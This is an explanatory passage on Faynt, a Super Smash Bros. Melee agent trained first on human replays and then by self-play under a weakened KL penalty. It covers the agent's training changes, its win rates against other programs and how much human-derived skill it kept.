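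### How Faynt went beyond its replays

Faynt, published in October 2026, shows how far an agent can get by starting with human data and relying on it less later. After supervised training on winners' play, Janati and colleagues trained both networks by self-play, with some early games against Melee's built-in computer player. The agents earned 1 point for taking an opponent's life and 0.01 for each percentage point of damage, plus small hand-designed rewards for good positioning. A KL penalty kept them close to their supervised policy.

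The smaller network's first run used a penalty weight of 0.1. After 45 hours of training, the network won only 6 of 34 games against one strong opponent and none of 34 against another. Longer training brought no clear improvement.

The researchers then started a second run from that agent, cutting the penalty weight to 0.003 and tripling the weight of the game reward's part of the loss. Together, these changes made the penalty about 100 times weaker relative to the game reward. Within about seven hours, the agent's advantage against a test opponent rose from 0.9 lives per minute to 2.5.

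This fits the idea that the human-based policy was holding the agent back, but the second run also differed in other ways. The researchers doubled the time over which the agent counted future rewards, removed the built-in opponent, and added penalties for departing from the agent's own recent policy and for abandoning moves that the supervised policy made. They acknowledge that they can't tell which change was responsible. The agents in two parallel runs, with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.03, also improved quickly, so the weight may not matter much once it is low enough.

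The table compares the two networks. Its last two columns show wins against a strong program that, like Faynt, had no added reaction delay.

| Network | Penalty weight | Wins against 14 other agents | Wins before self-play | Wins after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million parameters | 0.1 | 149 of 244 | 25 of 68 | 58 of 68 |
| 10 million parameters | 0.1, then 0.003 | 240 of 244 | 23 of 68 | 68 of 68 |

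The smaller network ended up much stronger, although the larger one had been better at predicting human moves. The 14 other agents had reaction delays of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which gave Faynt an advantage in those games. The last two columns are therefore better evidence of its strength.

During later training, Faynt kept more of what it had learned from human replays than the low penalty suggests. Melee has 26 characters, but Faynt's self-play used only Fox. Its knowledge specific to the other 25 came from replays. Even so, the smaller network won 165 of 168 games against seven agents that each played 12 characters, with both sides using the same character in each game. The penalty couldn't protect these skills directly because it applied only in matches between two Foxes. Skills that work for every character, such as timing and spacing, may have improved through practice with Fox.

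This result is much better than that of the NetHack experiment, in which fine-tuning alone destroyed most of what the agent had learned. However, Faynt's self-play was relatively short. The smaller network trained for about 380 million frames, or 74 days of play, and a longer run with one character might have done more damage to its play with the others.

The smaller network also won all 238 of its games against Phillip, a group of Melee agents from 2017 that learned without human replays, and the larger one won 234. Phillip is nine years older, so these results are weak evidence about the value of human data. A useful test would be to train a modern agent from scratch on the same emulator for the same amount of time.

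Janati and colleagues report games only against other programs, so it isn't known whether Faynt is stronger than the best human players. They also didn't measure how closely it still resembled human players after self-play.
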